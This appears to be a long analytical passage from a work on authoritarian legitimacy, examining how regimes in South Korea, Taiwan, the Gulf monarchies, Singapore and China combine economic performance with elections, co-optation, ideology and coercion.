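South Korea and Taiwan are the usual examples of the other half of the performance dilemma, in which success weakens a regime. In 1987 both economies were growing by more than 10 per cent a year. That June, mass protests in South Korea forced the military-backed government to concede direct presidential elections. In July, Taiwan's Nationalist Party ended 38 years of martial law.

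Neither South Korea's government nor Taiwan's had relied on growth alone. Gerschewski notes that both used the division of their country to justify their rule, with South Korea opposing the communist North and Taiwan the communist mainland. Both also used a great deal of force. South Korean troops killed many protesters in Gwangju in 1980. In Gerschewski's scheme, Taiwan began as an over-politicising regime under Chiang Kai-shek and gradually shifted towards the de-politicising type.

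The two cases show that people still demand a say in government when results are excellent, but not that the results had lost their value. Roh Tae-woo, the ruling party's candidate, won South Korea's presidential election in December 1987, helped by a divided opposition and probably also by the economy. A ruler with a good record can campaign on it in fair elections, but without them can't use it to answer the charge that nobody chose the government.

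### The Gulf monarchies

The best candidates for rule by results are the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Oil and gas revenue lets them offer citizens free schooling and health care, cheap energy, help with housing and secure government jobs, with little or no income tax. Scholars call states that live on such income rentier states, and some have argued that a ruler who takes no taxes and hands out benefits does not need to offer citizens representation. None of the six lets voters choose the head of government.

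But all of them have other supports as well:

- **Heredity and religion.** The ruling families present themselves as founders of the state, and most of them ruled before anyone found oil. The Saudi king is also Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques, and the monarchy has a long alliance with the religious establishment. In von Soest and Grauvogel's scheme, this gives the rulers a founding myth, an ideology, a claim based on lineage and, through orderly succession, a claim based on procedure.
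- **Co-optation.** Members of the ruling families hold many of the most powerful posts, such as the defence and interior ministries. Merchant families have traditionally received contracts and protected markets.
- **Consultation.** Kuwait had an elected assembly that could question ministers, although its rulers suspended it several times, most recently in 2024. The other monarchies have advisory or partly elected councils with less power.
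- **Repression.** The monarchies forbid or do not recognise political parties, and they prosecute people who criticise the ruler. In 2011 Bahrain's government crushed a mass uprising, with Saudi and Emirati forces in the country to support it.
- **Foreign protection.** An American-led coalition put Kuwait's ruling family back in power in 1991 after an Iraqi invasion, and the United States has kept forces in the region since.

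Foreign workers make up most of the population in several of these states. They can rarely become citizens, and the authorities can deport them. The rulers therefore have to satisfy only a minority of the people they govern, which makes generous benefits much easier to afford.

The Saudi monarchy's response to the Arab uprisings of 2011 shows how a government combines these supports. King Abdullah announced about 130 billion dollars in new spending. The package included results in the ordinary sense, such as half a million homes and a minimum wage for government employees, but also 60,000 new security jobs and money for religious institutions. The king evidently thought that benefits would help keep people quiet, but he was not willing to rely on them alone.

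The monarchies have also survived bad years. The price of oil fell from more than 100 dollars a barrel in mid-2014 to less than 30 in early 2016. Governments cut subsidies, and Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but no ruling family lost power. These cases do not pass the survival test, because the families kept their police, their religious standing and their foreign allies throughout. Most could also draw on large savings, so citizens felt only part of the fall in revenue. Still, these monarchies can withdraw some benefits without collapsing, which would be surprising if citizens obeyed only in exchange for money.

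### Rulers who never go without

None of these studies identifies a regime that survived on results alone. That might mean that no regime can, or that none has tried. Gerschewski's theory distinguishes two forms of each pillar: results and ideology, hard and soft repression, and formal and informal co-optation. If each of these six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and 45 regimes cannot cover them all. Results without the other five is one of those combinations, and if no regime in the data fits it, the method cannot show whether such a regime would have survived.

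Rulers have good reason not to rely on results alone. Suppose a ruler is 95 per cent sure that good results would be enough to stay in power, and is deciding whether to abolish the secret police. Abolishing them saves their cost but carries a 5 per cent chance of losing power. A ruler who weighs only these two things will keep the police if losing power is more than twenty times as bad as paying for them, which it easily is for someone who might face prison or exile. If all rulers reason like this, every regime will have secret police whether one in twenty needs them or all do, so a survey of regimes couldn't establish how many need them.

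Rulers also cannot easily find out whether they are in the 95 per cent, because the supports, especially fear and propaganda, hide how much of the approval is genuine.

Statistical comparisons between regimes with and without a given support run into a related problem, because rulers choose their supports. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that dictators set up legislatures when they need cooperation or fear rebellion. Rulers without a legislature may have felt safe enough not to need one, and that same security might keep them in power for a long time. In that case the data would understate how much a legislature helps the rulers who need one. If only well-organised regimes manage to run a legislature, the data would overstate the benefit.

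Results and supports are also hard to separate, even with perfect data, because many policies are both. Public order is one of the main results that authoritarian governments claim, and the police who produce it also carry out repression. Welfare benefits can likewise be both a result and a form of co-optation.

Regimes that gave up one support while their results were still good come closer to a test. Taiwan is the clearest example. The Nationalist Party lifted martial law in the middle of a boom and allowed opposition parties to compete. It stayed in power for another thirteen years and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. Its record of growth probably helped it survive the loss of its emergency powers, but by then it was also relying on election victories in their place.

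## Singapore's contested but managed elections, patronage and selective coercion

Few governments have a better record of growth and order than Singapore's, but the People's Action Party (PAP) has never relied on that record alone. It holds a general election at least every five years, runs a large network that helps and organises residents, pays heavily to recruit able people, promotes its own idea of good government, and uses the law against some opponents. Elections are the hardest of these to judge, because the voting is honest but the contest strongly favours the PAP.

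### An honest count on uneven ground

Voting is compulsory, and International IDEA's *Ruling party retains supermajority in general election* (2025) puts turnout at 92.5 per cent in May 2025. Opposition parties are legal, draw tens of thousands to their rallies, and sometimes win seats. Weiss, Loke and Choa (2016), in *The 2015 General Election and Singapore's Political Forecast*, find no fault with the voting itself. Some voters doubt that their vote is secret because ballot papers carry serial numbers, and opposition parties have had to reassure them.

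The ruling party has advantages in the timing and rules of elections. The Elections Department belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Singaporean general election*, and the prime minister picks the date. Parties may hold rallies and campaign openly only during the official campaign, which must last between nine and 56 days. In 2015 it lasted ten days, including a "cooling-off day" when nobody may campaign. Opposition parties cannot book vehicles and sound equipment until they know the date, and then they compete with one another for them. The law also bans election surveys during the campaign, so small parties cannot use them to decide where to send volunteers.

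Campaign spending and media coverage add to the PAP's advantage. Weiss and colleagues report that in 2015 the PAP spent SG$2.16 per voter and the opposition parties together spent SG$0.73, both below the legal limit of SG$4. Each party gets television time in proportion to its number of candidates, which helps whichever party contests the most seats. The main newspapers and broadcasters favour the government.

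### Teams and boundaries

Most members of parliament represent a Group Representation Constituency (GRC), a district in which each party fields a team and the team with the most votes wins every seat. In 2025, 18 GRCs of four or five members accounted for 82 of the 97 seats, and single-member districts for the other 15. At least one member of each team must belong to an ethnic minority, which is the official reason for having GRCs. When the government proposed the system in the 1980s, many submissions to parliament from minority groups warned that Malay members would merely "tag along" with the ruling party's teams.

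GRCs make it harder for a small party to stand, because it must find four or five credible candidates, including one from the required minority, and pay a deposit for each. In 2015 the deposit was SG$14,500 per candidate, or SG$72,500 for a team of five, and a team lost it by polling less than 12.5 per cent. The PAP can put newcomers on a team led by a popular minister, but the rule can also hurt the party. In 2011 the Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, won Aljunied, defeating a PAP team that included the foreign minister and another cabinet minister. Tan and Wong (2016), in *The Evolution of Political Legitimacy in Singapore*, note that the opposition had never won a GRC before.

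Singapore redraws its electoral map before each election. Voters and parties had 49 days between the new map and polling in 2015, 119 in 2020 and 53 in 2025, based on the release dates in Elections Department Singapore's *Reports of Electoral Boundaries Review Committee*. The 2025 map left only five group representation constituencies and four single-member districts unchanged, according to Oh (2025) in *Changes to majority of electoral divisions with more MPs*. The political scientist Walid Jumblatt Abdullah pointed out in NTU's *Sharp increase in number of voters* (2025) that the changes affected almost every district where observers expected a close race.

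The official explanation for redrawing the electoral map is population growth. The Electoral Boundaries Review Committee (2025), a group of senior civil servants, reported that the electorate had grown unevenly, by about 102,000 since 2020. The single-member district of Hong Kah North had 45,586 electors, against a national average of about 28,500 per seat. The prime minister had told the committee to keep that average, the typical size of GRCs and the share of single-member seats about the same. Its map did all three, and no seat ended up with many more or fewer electors than the rest. But his instructions did not mention keeping neighbourhoods together or giving parties time to adjust. In *Building a democratic society*, the media scholar Cherian George (2025) objects that the committee redrew districts in which opposition parties had invested for years after coming close in 2020.

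Redrawn boundaries seem to have turned West Coast from a close seat into a safe one for the PAP. The party held this GRC in 2020 with about 52 per cent of the vote. The boundary committee then moved 28,503 of its electors to Tanjong Pagar and added 41,404 from Jurong, where the PAP had won about 75 per cent. If people in the areas that moved had voted like the rest of their old district, the new boundaries alone would have raised the PAP's 2020 share to about 58 per cent. In 2025 the party won the new district with 60 per cent. It would probably have held the old one too, since its national share rose by more than four points.

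Redrawing electoral boundaries may work mainly by discouraging challengers. The Workers' Party contested Marine Parade in 2020 but did not enter a team in 2025, after the electoral boundaries committee redrew and renamed the constituency. The PAP won all five seats there without a vote.

### From votes to seats

The PAP won 65.57 per cent of the vote in 2025 and 87 of the 97 seats, up from 61.24 per cent in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore GE2025* (2025). The voting figures cover only the 92 contested seats. The results for each district, in Elections Department Singapore's *Alphabetical listing*, show how two-thirds of the votes became nine-tenths of the seats:

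- The PAP received 1,570,803 votes and its opponents 824,862.
- With those votes the PAP won 82 of the 92 contested seats, or 89 per cent. Adding the five uncontested seats gives 87 of 97, or 90 per cent.
- If parties had won contested seats in proportion to their votes, the PAP would have had about 60 of the 92, and 65 of the 97 in all. The voting system was therefore worth about 22 extra seats.
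- The PAP needed about 19,000 votes for each seat it won in a contest, and the opposition needed about 82,000.

In Tampines, a five-member GRC, the PAP beat the Workers' Party by 71,589 votes to 65,197. If about 3,200 PAP voters had switched to the Workers' Party, it would have won all five seats. Across the eight districts both parties contested, the Workers' Party received slightly more votes than the PAP, 359,161 against 357,516, but won 10 of the 26 seats. Other opposition parties and independents received about 466,000 votes elsewhere and won no seats.

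The 2020 result was similar. The PAP won 83 of 93 seats, or 89 per cent, with 61 per cent of the vote. At the next election its share of the vote rose by more than four points but its share of the seats rose by only half a point, because the Workers' Party held all ten of its seats. Big changes in opinion can therefore have little effect on the makeup of parliament.

Such disproportion does not prove manipulation. Singapore inherited first-past-the-post voting from Britain, where the Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in 2024 with 34 per cent of the vote. If the same percentage of voters in every contested district had switched from the PAP to its strongest rival in 2025, leaving the PAP with half the national vote, it would still have won 58 of the 97 seats. It would have lost its majority at about 47 per cent of the vote. The PAP's advantage is therefore real but not unbeatable,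 although this estimate assumes that weak parties in safe PAP districts could attract voters as easily as the Workers' Party does.

Since 1984, the opposition's best losing candidates have been able to enter parliament as non-constituency members. The scheme now brings the opposition up to at least twelve members, and in 2025 this added two. Voters who want to hear criticism in parliament can get some without voting out a PAP member, so they have one less reason to vote against the party.

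### Votes do not follow growth

If Singaporeans simply rewarded growth, the PAP would do best in years of high growth. The table shows its election results alongside the official growth rate for each election year, as since revised and rounded to the nearest whole per cent.

| Election | PAP share of votes | Seats with a contest | Seats the PAP won | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | 75.3% | 29 of 84 | 82 | −1% |
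| May 2006 | 66.6% | 47 of 84 | 82 | 9% |
| May 2011 | 60.1% | 82 of 87 | 81 | 6% |
| September 2015 | about 70% | 89 of 89 | 83 | 3% |
| July 2020 | 61.2% | 93 of 93 | 83 | −4% |
| May 2025 | 65.6% | 92 of 97 | 87 | 5% |

Across the six elections, the correlation between economic growth and the People's Action Party's vote share is close to zero. The party won its largest share in 2001, during a recession and weeks after the September 11 attacks. The only other election held while the economy was shrinking, during the pandemic in 2020, produced one of its weakest results. Its worst result came in 2011, after the economy had grown by about 14.5 per cent in 2010, one of the fastest years in the country's history.

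Six elections are a small sample, and their vote shares are not quite comparable. In 2001 the opposition contested only about a third of the seats, so nobody knows how the rest of the country would have voted. Weiss and colleagues note that part of the PAP's gain in 2015 came from previously uncontested districts, where weak challengers let it win almost 80 per cent of the vote. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters look mainly at growth.

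Voters may still be judging results. Economic growth is an average, and the complaints in 2011 were about things that fast growth had made worse. The government's strategy relied on immigration, which people blamed for crowding, competition for jobs and more expensive housing. This version of the theory is more plausible but harder to refute, because after any election an analyst can find some result that pleased or annoyed voters.

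### What the government changed after 2011

Three months after the PAP's losses in 2011, the government's preferred candidate for president, Tony Tan, won with 35.2 per cent of the vote. Tan Cheng Bock, a former PAP member of parliament known for speaking out, received 34.8 per cent.

The government responded by spending more and moving to the left. It subsidised health care and childcare, gave tax rebates and training credits, and acted to cool the housing market. The largest item was an SG$8 billion package of health subsidies for older citizens. It also cut ministers' pay by about a third. But in 2013 it published a plan for a population of 6.9 million, compared with about 5.5 million in 2015, which annoyed many voters and even some PAP members of parliament.

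In 2015 the PAP's vote share rose by almost ten percentage points. Weiss and colleagues think that material benefits probably swayed the most votes, but also list other causes. Lee Kuan Yew had died that March, and the country had just celebrated fifty years of independence. PAP speakers stressed the troubles of neighbouring countries, and the opposition parties quarrelled over who would stand where. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes using a single election.

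The 2011 vote revealed discontent that the excellent growth figures for 2010 did not show. The policies that followed improved the results by which the PAP asks to be judged, so some of its later performance depended on holding an election it could partly lose.

The pressure did not last. After its strong win in 2015, the PAP went back to its familiar authoritarian strategy, according to a 2020 article by Abdullah summarised by AcademiaSG, a website run by Singaporean academics. Abdullah attributes this to a weak opposition and a lack of real reformers within the PAP.

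### A mandate, or a verdict on competence

Political scientist Lee Morgenbesser argues in *Timing is Everything?* that flawed elections themselves give a ruling party legitimacy, and calls this process autonomous legitimation. The party pretends to follow the constitution and citizens' shared beliefs about how people should win power. By voting, citizens take part in a procedure that seems to bind them to obey the winner. The party also times elections to claim one of three kinds of mandate: approval of its response to an event, permission to carry out a policy, or a reward for what it has already done.

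The election dates fit this account fairly well. The PAP called the 2001 election during a security scare and the 2020 election during a pandemic, and both times asked voters to trust it in a crisis. It held the 2015 election five weeks after the anniversary celebrations. Its speeches reminded voters that it had taken the country "from Third World to First", in effect asking them to reward it.

*The autocratic mandate*, Griffith University's summary of Morgenbesser's argument, explains that Singaporeans grant the PAP legitimacy not only through elections but also for its performance, style of government and values, and that the unfairness of the elections has done the party little harm. Co-optation and mild repression also help keep it in power. In *Behind the Facade*, Morgenbesser argues that elections of this kind also help rulers gather information and manage their own elite.

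On the rival reading, an election shows how competent voters think the PAP is but adds nothing to its right to rule. Political scientists call this valence voting, in which people agree on what they want, such as safety and affordable homes, and vote for whoever seems more able to provide it. George's analysis of the 2025 election gives this view some support. The PAP won 79 per cent in Ang Mo Kio against two minor parties, but 40 per cent in Aljunied against the leaders of the Workers' Party. People in the two districts are unlikely to differ that much in what they want from a government, so the quality of the challengers is a better explanation.

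The two readings imply different outcomes if the PAP governs badly for years. If its elections create a sense of obligation, a win should renew its standing even then, whereas if they only measure voters' judgment of its competence, that judgment would turn against it. Singapore has not tested this, because the PAP did well enough in the pandemic to keep most voters, and the six elections in the table include no long slump of the kind Huntington asked about.

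The behaviour of the losing parties favours Morgenbesser. They accept the election results and keep standing, and the leaders of the Workers' Party present themselves as a check on the PAP more than as its replacement. A government that performed well but held no elections would have no similar way to get its opponents to acknowledge its right to govern. That acknowledgement does not depend on the government's performance, although the size of the PAP's majority probably does.

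### Letters, estates and grassroots bodies

Between elections, the PAP keeps in touch with voters through Meet-the-People Sessions. One evening a week, residents queue to see their member of parliament about a flat, a fine, a visa or money problems, and the member signs a letter of appeal to the relevant agency. Ong (2015), in *Complementary Institutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, estimated that 87 members seeing 30 residents a week would produce about 135,000 letters a year. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, signed more than 5,500 in 2012.

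At Meet-the-People Sessions, Singapore's ruling People's Action Party writes letters of appeal to the government on residents' behalf, even though it controls that government. Ong took part in the sessions for a year, interviewed about a dozen volunteers, and concluded that the sessions help the party in three ways. First, the party learns what people are unhappy about between elections. In 2014, for example, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong explained a change to a housing scheme for older people by describing the sort of resident who had come to him for help. Second, the sessions bring in young volunteers and give party workers a reason to stay, since volunteers write up cases together and often go for supper with the member of parliament afterwards. Third, the sessions display the party's view of itself, in which capable people at the top look after everybody else.

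David Marshall, Singapore's first chief minister and not a PAP member, started Meet-the-People Sessions in 1955 to make colonial officials answer to the public. Opposition members of parliament hold them too, but in worse conditions. After four opposition candidates won seats in 1991, the housing agency stopped members from building offices on the open ground floors of public housing blocks. PAP members moved into the party's air-conditioned kindergartens, while opposition members see residents at folding tables in the open space.

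Ong does not regard the sessions as vote-buying, because members must help anyone who comes and cannot find out how anyone voted. The study does not show that the sessions win votes, and research on similar services in democracies has found mixed effects. Ong does not claim that the PAP would fall without the sessions.

Help for whole districts is closer to patronage. The People's Association, a state body whose chairman is the prime minister, runs community centres and residents' committees. It is officially non-partisan, but it appoints PAP politicians as its advisers in every district. In districts the opposition holds, the adviser is usually the person who hopes to win the seat back. Advisers have a say over some public money for local facilities. In 2015, Pritam Singh of the Workers' Party complained that Aljunied had received about SG$4 million a year from one kind of improvement grant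 under the PAP, but nothing since it elected the opposition in 2011.

PAP leaders used to link public benefits to votes openly. The party offered faster upgrading of housing estates to districts that supported it, and before the 2011 election its leaders warned that voters who chose the opposition would regret it. By 2015 the party had softened this message, though people still had doubts. In a 2016 by-election, the PAP candidate promised the district a SG$1.9 million upgrading plan but insisted that it did not depend on winning.

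Members of parliament have also run their district's town council since 1988, so voters judge an opposition party on cleaning and lift repairs as well as on policy. Few small parties have the capacity to run a council. In 2015 the PAP and the press drew heavy attention to alleged financial mismanagement in the Workers' Party's council, which probably lost the party votes outside the area it ran. The arrangement pushes every contest towards administrative competence, where the PAP has a large advantage because it has governed since 1959.

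### Recruiting the able

The PAP recruits future ministers from the civil service, the armed forces and the professions, inviting them to stand for election. It also has close ties with the unions. Ng Chee Meng, head of the national trade union federation, won Jalan Kayu for the party in 2025 with 51.5 per cent of the vote. Students at some of the best schools can spend time attached to a member of parliament. People who might have organised an opposition therefore meet the ruling party early and on good terms.

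Singapore's ruling party recruits ministers partly with high pay. Even after a pay cut following the 2011 election, a new minister earned about SG$1.1 million a year and the prime minister about SG$2.2 million, under a formula linked to the incomes of the country's highest earners. The government argues that high pay attracts people who could earn as much elsewhere and keeps them honest. It is also a form of co-optation, unusual in that the salaries are public and the party wants competence as well as loyalty in return.

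Ong names elitism, meritocracy and pragmatism as the main ideas in the ideology that justifies rule by such people. Together they mean that a small group chosen for ability should do whatever works. Lee Kuan Yew said in 2008 that the system could not run on "inadequate, mediocre men". Rodan (2017) observes that PAP leaders believe the integrity of this elite makes political accountability between elections unnecessary. On that view, the main protection against abuse of power is the character of those in power.

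The PAP also appeals to communitarian values to justify its rule. In 1991 the government published a set of "Shared Values", which placed the nation before the community, society above the self, and consensus over conflict. PAP leaders describe Singapore as a small and vulnerable country in a dangerous region, and say it needs a strong government. These ideas make opposing the government look like a risk to the whole country.

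The PAP's reputation for results depends partly on its ideology, although the party often says it has none and cares only about what works. Whether a policy works depends on what people want it to achieve, and a citizen who cares more about free speech or equality than about efficient administration could be less impressed by the same record. Through schools, speeches and national campaigns, the party has encouraged people to judge governments by the things the PAP does best.

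### Calibrated coercion

Early PAP governments used force openly. In 1963, operations against alleged communists put more than a hundred people in detention, including leaders of the main opposition party. Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament whom the government accused of communism, spent more than 25 years in detention or under restriction without trial. The Internal Security Act still allows detention without trial.

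George (2005), in *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore*, argues that the ruling party came to use much less force without losing control because it learned to apply only as much as necessary. In May 1971, before this change, the government detained four executives of a Chinese-language newspaper and withdrew the licence of the English-language *Singapore Herald*. Another paper closed after officials accused it of taking communist money. The government won, but students and other readers raised funds to save the *Herald*, and some foreign businesses worried about arbitrary interference.

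A 1974 law gave the government a quieter way to control the press. Newspaper companies had to sell shares to the public, and later no ordinary shareholder could own more than 3 per cent, so no wealthy family could back a critical paper. The law also created management shares with 200 times the voting power of ordinary shares, and the government approved who held them. They went to banks and other establishment bodies with an interest in stability. The government could therefore leave the newspapers in private hands, and journalists learned to censor themselves.

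George argues that mild coercion causes less outrage for opponents to use and lets business carry on. People also notice it less, so the party's rule seems to rest on consent alone. But few governments could copy this approach, because it requires leaders who expect to be in power for a long time, firm control of the police and army, and restrictions on unions, universities and associations as well as the press. George admits that it is impossible to confirm how deliberate the restraint was, because PAP leaders rarely discuss coercion.

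The argument makes it harder to test whether results keep the PAP in power. If coercion works best when nobody notices it, an observer who sees a calm and prosperous country will give results too much credit. It is also possible to give them too little, since George treats sound economic policy and a persuasive national ideology as pillars of the party's rule alongside coercion. Weiss and colleagues found in 2015 that the old "climate of fear" had faded, and that people at opposition rallies bought souvenirs and enjoyed themselves.

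Three kinds of law do most of the work now:

- **Defamation.** PAP leaders have won large damages from critics over several decades. Bankrupts cannot stand for parliament, so a lawsuit can end a political career. Chee Soon Juan, leader of the Singapore Democratic Party, went bankrupt in 2006 after losing to Lee Kuan Yew and Goh Chok Tong, and could not stand again until 2015. In 2025 Chee lost a single-member district by 1,435 votes. The leaders say that they must defend their reputations because the public has to be able to trust them.
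- **Online falsehoods.** Since 2019 any minister has been able to order a person or a platform to put a correction beside a statement of fact that the minister considers false, or to remove it. The recipient must obey first and can appeal afterwards, finally to the courts. The government argues that a correction leaves the original for readers to compare.
- **Foreign interference.** A 2021 law lets the home affairs minister order internet companies to block content or hand over information when the minister suspects a foreign campaign. Appeals against these orders go to a special tribunal instead of the ordinary courts. The authorities can also designate people as politically significant, who must then declare foreign donations and ties.

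The government justifies the last two laws by citing the risk that lies or foreign money could turn ethnic groups against one another in a small, open country. That risk is real, but the falsehoods law also makes ministers the first judges of factual claims about their own performance. After the 2025 election, George asked the prime minister to stop using correction orders and defamation suits where an ordinary reply would do, and accused ministries of keeping young people with activist backgrounds out of university jobs. The existence of these powers matters more for the visibility test, the test of whether citizens can judge results without official shaping, than how often ministers use them, because critics who know about them may decide not to publish.

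### The Pritam Singh case

Pritam Singh, who leads the Workers' Party, became Singapore's first official Leader of the Opposition in 2020, a post with extra pay and staff. In August 2021 Raeesah Khan, a new member of parliament from the party, lied to parliament about how the police had treated a rape victim. She admitted it that November and resigned. A parliamentary committee, with seven PAP members out of eight, then investigated what Singh had known. It concluded that he had guided Khan to keep up the lie, and parliament referred the case to the public prosecutor.

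In February 2025 a court convicted Singh on two charges of lying to the committee and fined him SG$7,000 on each. He would have lost his seat if the fine for either offence had been SG$10,000 or more. In the general election that May, his team won Aljunied again with 59.7 per cent of the vote, almost the same share as in 2020, so voters there do not seem to have held the conviction against the team.

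The High Court upheld the conviction in December 2025. *Pritam Singh re-elected, cementing his position as Workers' Party chief* (Ng, Tham and Yap, 2026) reports that in January 2026 parliament declared Singh unsuitable to be Leader of the Opposition, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong removed him from the post. Wong invited the Workers' Party to nominate someone else, but it declined. The party's own disciplinary panel found that Singh had broken its constitution, and its executive committee sent him a letter of reprimand.

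Twenty-five party members had already demanded a special meeting to make Singh account for the conviction and resign. The meeting took place on 28 June 2026. Singh won about 80 per cent of the vote in a secret ballot, according to party sources, and the party then re-elected him leader unopposed.

The government sees this as the law applying to everybody. Two courts agreed that Singh had lied under questioning by parliament. It can also point to S. Iswaran, a PAP transport minister, who went to prison in 2024 for accepting gifts and obstructing justice. Critics reply that the PAP controlled every political step, including the committee that investigated Singh, the vote that declared him unfit and the decision to remove him. Harpreet Singh, a senior lawyer and fellow member of Pritam Singh's party, praised his calm under "sustained political pressure" but accepted that the judgment stands.

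The critics' account is weaker on the facts of the case than on the institutions around it, since the party's own panel also found fault with Singh. The outcome resembles what George described twenty years earlier. Nobody went to prison and Singh kept his seat, so the public had little to be outraged about. But the case occupied the largest opposition party for nearly five years and left parliament without an official Leader of the Opposition.

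## China's record since 1989: nationalism, consultation and coercion

The Chinese Communist Party never faces an election it could lose, so it cannot claim a mandate from voters as Singapore's ruling party does. Since 1989 it has supplemented its record of growth by teaching patriotism, inviting complaints, giving successful business people a place in the system and funding a large security apparatus. It was doing so even during the first two decades of that period, when the economy grew very fast.

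### The lessons of 1989

By 1989, ten years of market reform had made most Chinese people better off. That spring, students in Beijing and many other cities called for political liberalisation. Urban workers joined them, angry about inflation and worried about plans to end lifetime state jobs and their benefits. On 4 June the army cleared the protesters from Tiananmen Square and the streets around it, killing hundreds of people and by some estimates thousands. On the same day the trade union movement Solidarity won a surprise victory in the first round of Poland's elections. By the end of 1991 ten communist governments had collapsed, including the Soviet Union's.

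In *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party*, Dimitrov (2024) uses internal party documents and published speeches to work out what the leaders learned. Their main conclusion was that the party must keep its monopoly on power and allow no political liberalisation. They also decided to reform the economy gradually, look after the people who lost out, and guard against hostile foreign influence. Dimitrov identifies four threats that worried them and argues that the response to each is now reaching its limit.

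| Threat | Response | Signs of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic stagnation | More room for private business | Reform has stalled, and the state has reined in online finance, e-commerce and ride-hailing firms |
| Social discontent | Health care and pensions for almost everyone | Benefits remain very unequal, and land seizures and demolitions cause anger |
| Foreign ideas | Patriotic teaching and home-grown culture | New limits on pop stars and computer games take away entertainment that kept people away from politics |
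| Political pluralism | Bringing possible rivals into the party | Critical intellectuals, some ethnic minorities and many people in Hong Kong stay outside |

Growth and welfare were only half of this programme, and the party pursued even those partly to avoid unrest. A 1986 law prepared the way for state firms to go bankrupt, but large-scale restructuring began only in 1997. By then many urban workers could buy their flats from their employers below the market price, and those who lost their jobs had time to retrain.

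The four responses may look more like a single plan in hindsight than they did to the officials involved. Patriotic education began in the 1980s as part of a campaign against "bourgeois liberalisation", and most villagers had no public health insurance until the 2000s. The events of 1989 probably made the leadership more determined to do what some officials already wanted.

### Teaching people to love the country

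Five days after the Beijing killings of June 1989, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told commanders of the martial law troops that the biggest mistake of the previous ten years had been in education, above all ideological and political education. In 1994 the party's Central Committee issued an outline for teaching patriotism at every level from nursery school to university. School history, which had mostly been about class struggle, now gave much more space to the "century of humiliation", the period from the Opium War of 1839 to Japan's defeat in 1945 in which foreign powers invaded China and took territory and privileges. In 1997 the party's propaganda department named 100 museums, battlefields and memorials as bases for patriotic education.

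The new history gave the party a different claim to rule. Under Mao, the party had promised communism. After 1994 it presented itself mainly as the force that had ended the humiliation and made China strong. Von Soest and Grauvogel found founding myths of this kind in most closed regimes. A founding myth is less vulnerable to recession than a claim based on growth, because it rests on past events, in this case the victory of 1949.

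Other cultural policies had the same aim. Universities set up institutes for traditional learning, and provinces reduced the weight of English in the university entrance examination. Censors admit at most 34 foreign films a year on terms that give the studios a share of ticket sales. According to Dimitrov, foreign films' share of cinema viewing fell from 55 per cent in 2012 to 12 per cent in 2021, although the pandemic had also disrupted Hollywood's releases by then. Domestic brands such as Huawei and Li-Ning began to advertise themselves as a patriotic choice.

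Xi Jinping began to speak of a "Chinese Dream" in late 2012, meaning the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Jacobin's *Xi Jinping's Chinese Dream Has Replaced the Maoist Credo* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Teemu Ruskola, contrasts this with the American dream, which is about individuals. Ruskola argues that China's leaders now appeal more to a rejuvenated future than to the revolutionary past, and that their bargain with the public is practical, stability in return for continued growth. But Wang Qishan appealed to history in 2015 to explain the party's legitimacy, and the party still guards its version of the past closely. Officials may not discuss the party's historical mistakes, one of seven subjects that the leadership ruled out.

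Perry points out that the party presents itself as the heir to five thousand years of Chinese civilisation, yet it imported its institutions and ideology from the Soviet Union. China's present borders also date largely from the conquests of the eighteenth century, when the ruling dynasty was Manchu and therefore foreign. Perry doubts that a distorted account of history can support a government for long if people are free to challenge it. This helps explain why people in China are not free to do so.

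Under Xi, much of this policy has become law. A 2018 statute forbids insulting the country's heroes and martyrs, and a 2021 amendment to the criminal code made doing so punishable by up to three years in prison. China passed the Patriotic Education Law in October 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. The 1994 outline had been a party policy carried out mainly by schools and propaganda offices. The new law also gives duties to parents, employers, museums, religious groups and internet companies, and it covers Hong Kong and Macau. Primary schools already teach a compulsory course on Xi Jinping's thought. Since the late 2010s the state has required religious bodies to adapt their teaching to party goals, and Dimitrov reports that religious services are supposed to include discussion of party congress decisions.

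The party evidently believes this teaching works, and Dimitrov cites one study of Peking University students that supports this belief. Students who had taken a more ideological politics course at school trusted officials more and Western-style democracy less.

### How Chinese scholars discussed legitimacy

In the 2000s, Chinese academics and party researchers openly debated why the party had a right to rule. A 2004 Central Committee resolution encouraged the debate by warning that the party was not born to power and would not keep it forever without effort. In a 2009 study, Gilley and Holbig coded the arguments in 168 articles on the subject from Chinese journals.

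Ideology, better institutions and social justice were among the strategies that the articles most often recommended for the future. Few authors proposed liberal reforms, but Gilley and Holbig still considered liberalism a powerful criticism of the existing system. Some articles called for political competition or argued that legitimacy should rest on human rights. The authors knew Western theory well and frequently cited Weber, Huntington and Easton. Long Taijiang and Wang Bangzuo, writing in a Shanghai journal in 2005, described a "political performance trap" in which economic growth fails to secure legitimacy.

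Zeng's *The Debate on Regime Legitimacy in China* reviewed 125 Chinese articles on regime legitimacy from 2008 to 2012. China came through the global financial crisis better than most large economies in those years, and many foreign observers were impressed. Zeng found the Chinese authors much more pessimistic than the foreigners. They wrote more about ideology than Western scholars did and had less faith in performance legitimacy.

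These authors worked under censorship, many of them in the party's own schools, and recommending more ideology was safe. The balance of the articles is therefore better evidence of what the party was willing to hear than of what each author privately thought. Well before the economy slowed, the party allowed its own researchers to argue in print that growth would not be enough.

### Whether nationalism is a reserve

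Scholars disagree about how much support nationalism could give the party if growth failed. Zhao has argued that nationalism among ordinary Chinese people stayed fairly weak despite the party's campaigns. In May 1999 American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, and crowds of students attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Zhao then surveyed and interviewed students at elite universities in Beijing and concluded that their anger was passing outrage rather than lasting hostility to the United States.

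That research is more than twenty-five years old, and the students had grown up before the patriotic curriculum took full effect. Other scholars, such as Peter Hays Gries in *China's New Nationalism* (2004), see popular nationalism as sincere and partly independent of the state. In 2012, protests over islands claimed by both China and Japan spread to well over a hundred cities. Such nationalism would be a real reserve of diffuse support, but the party could not fully control it, and nationalists can turn on a government that seems weak.

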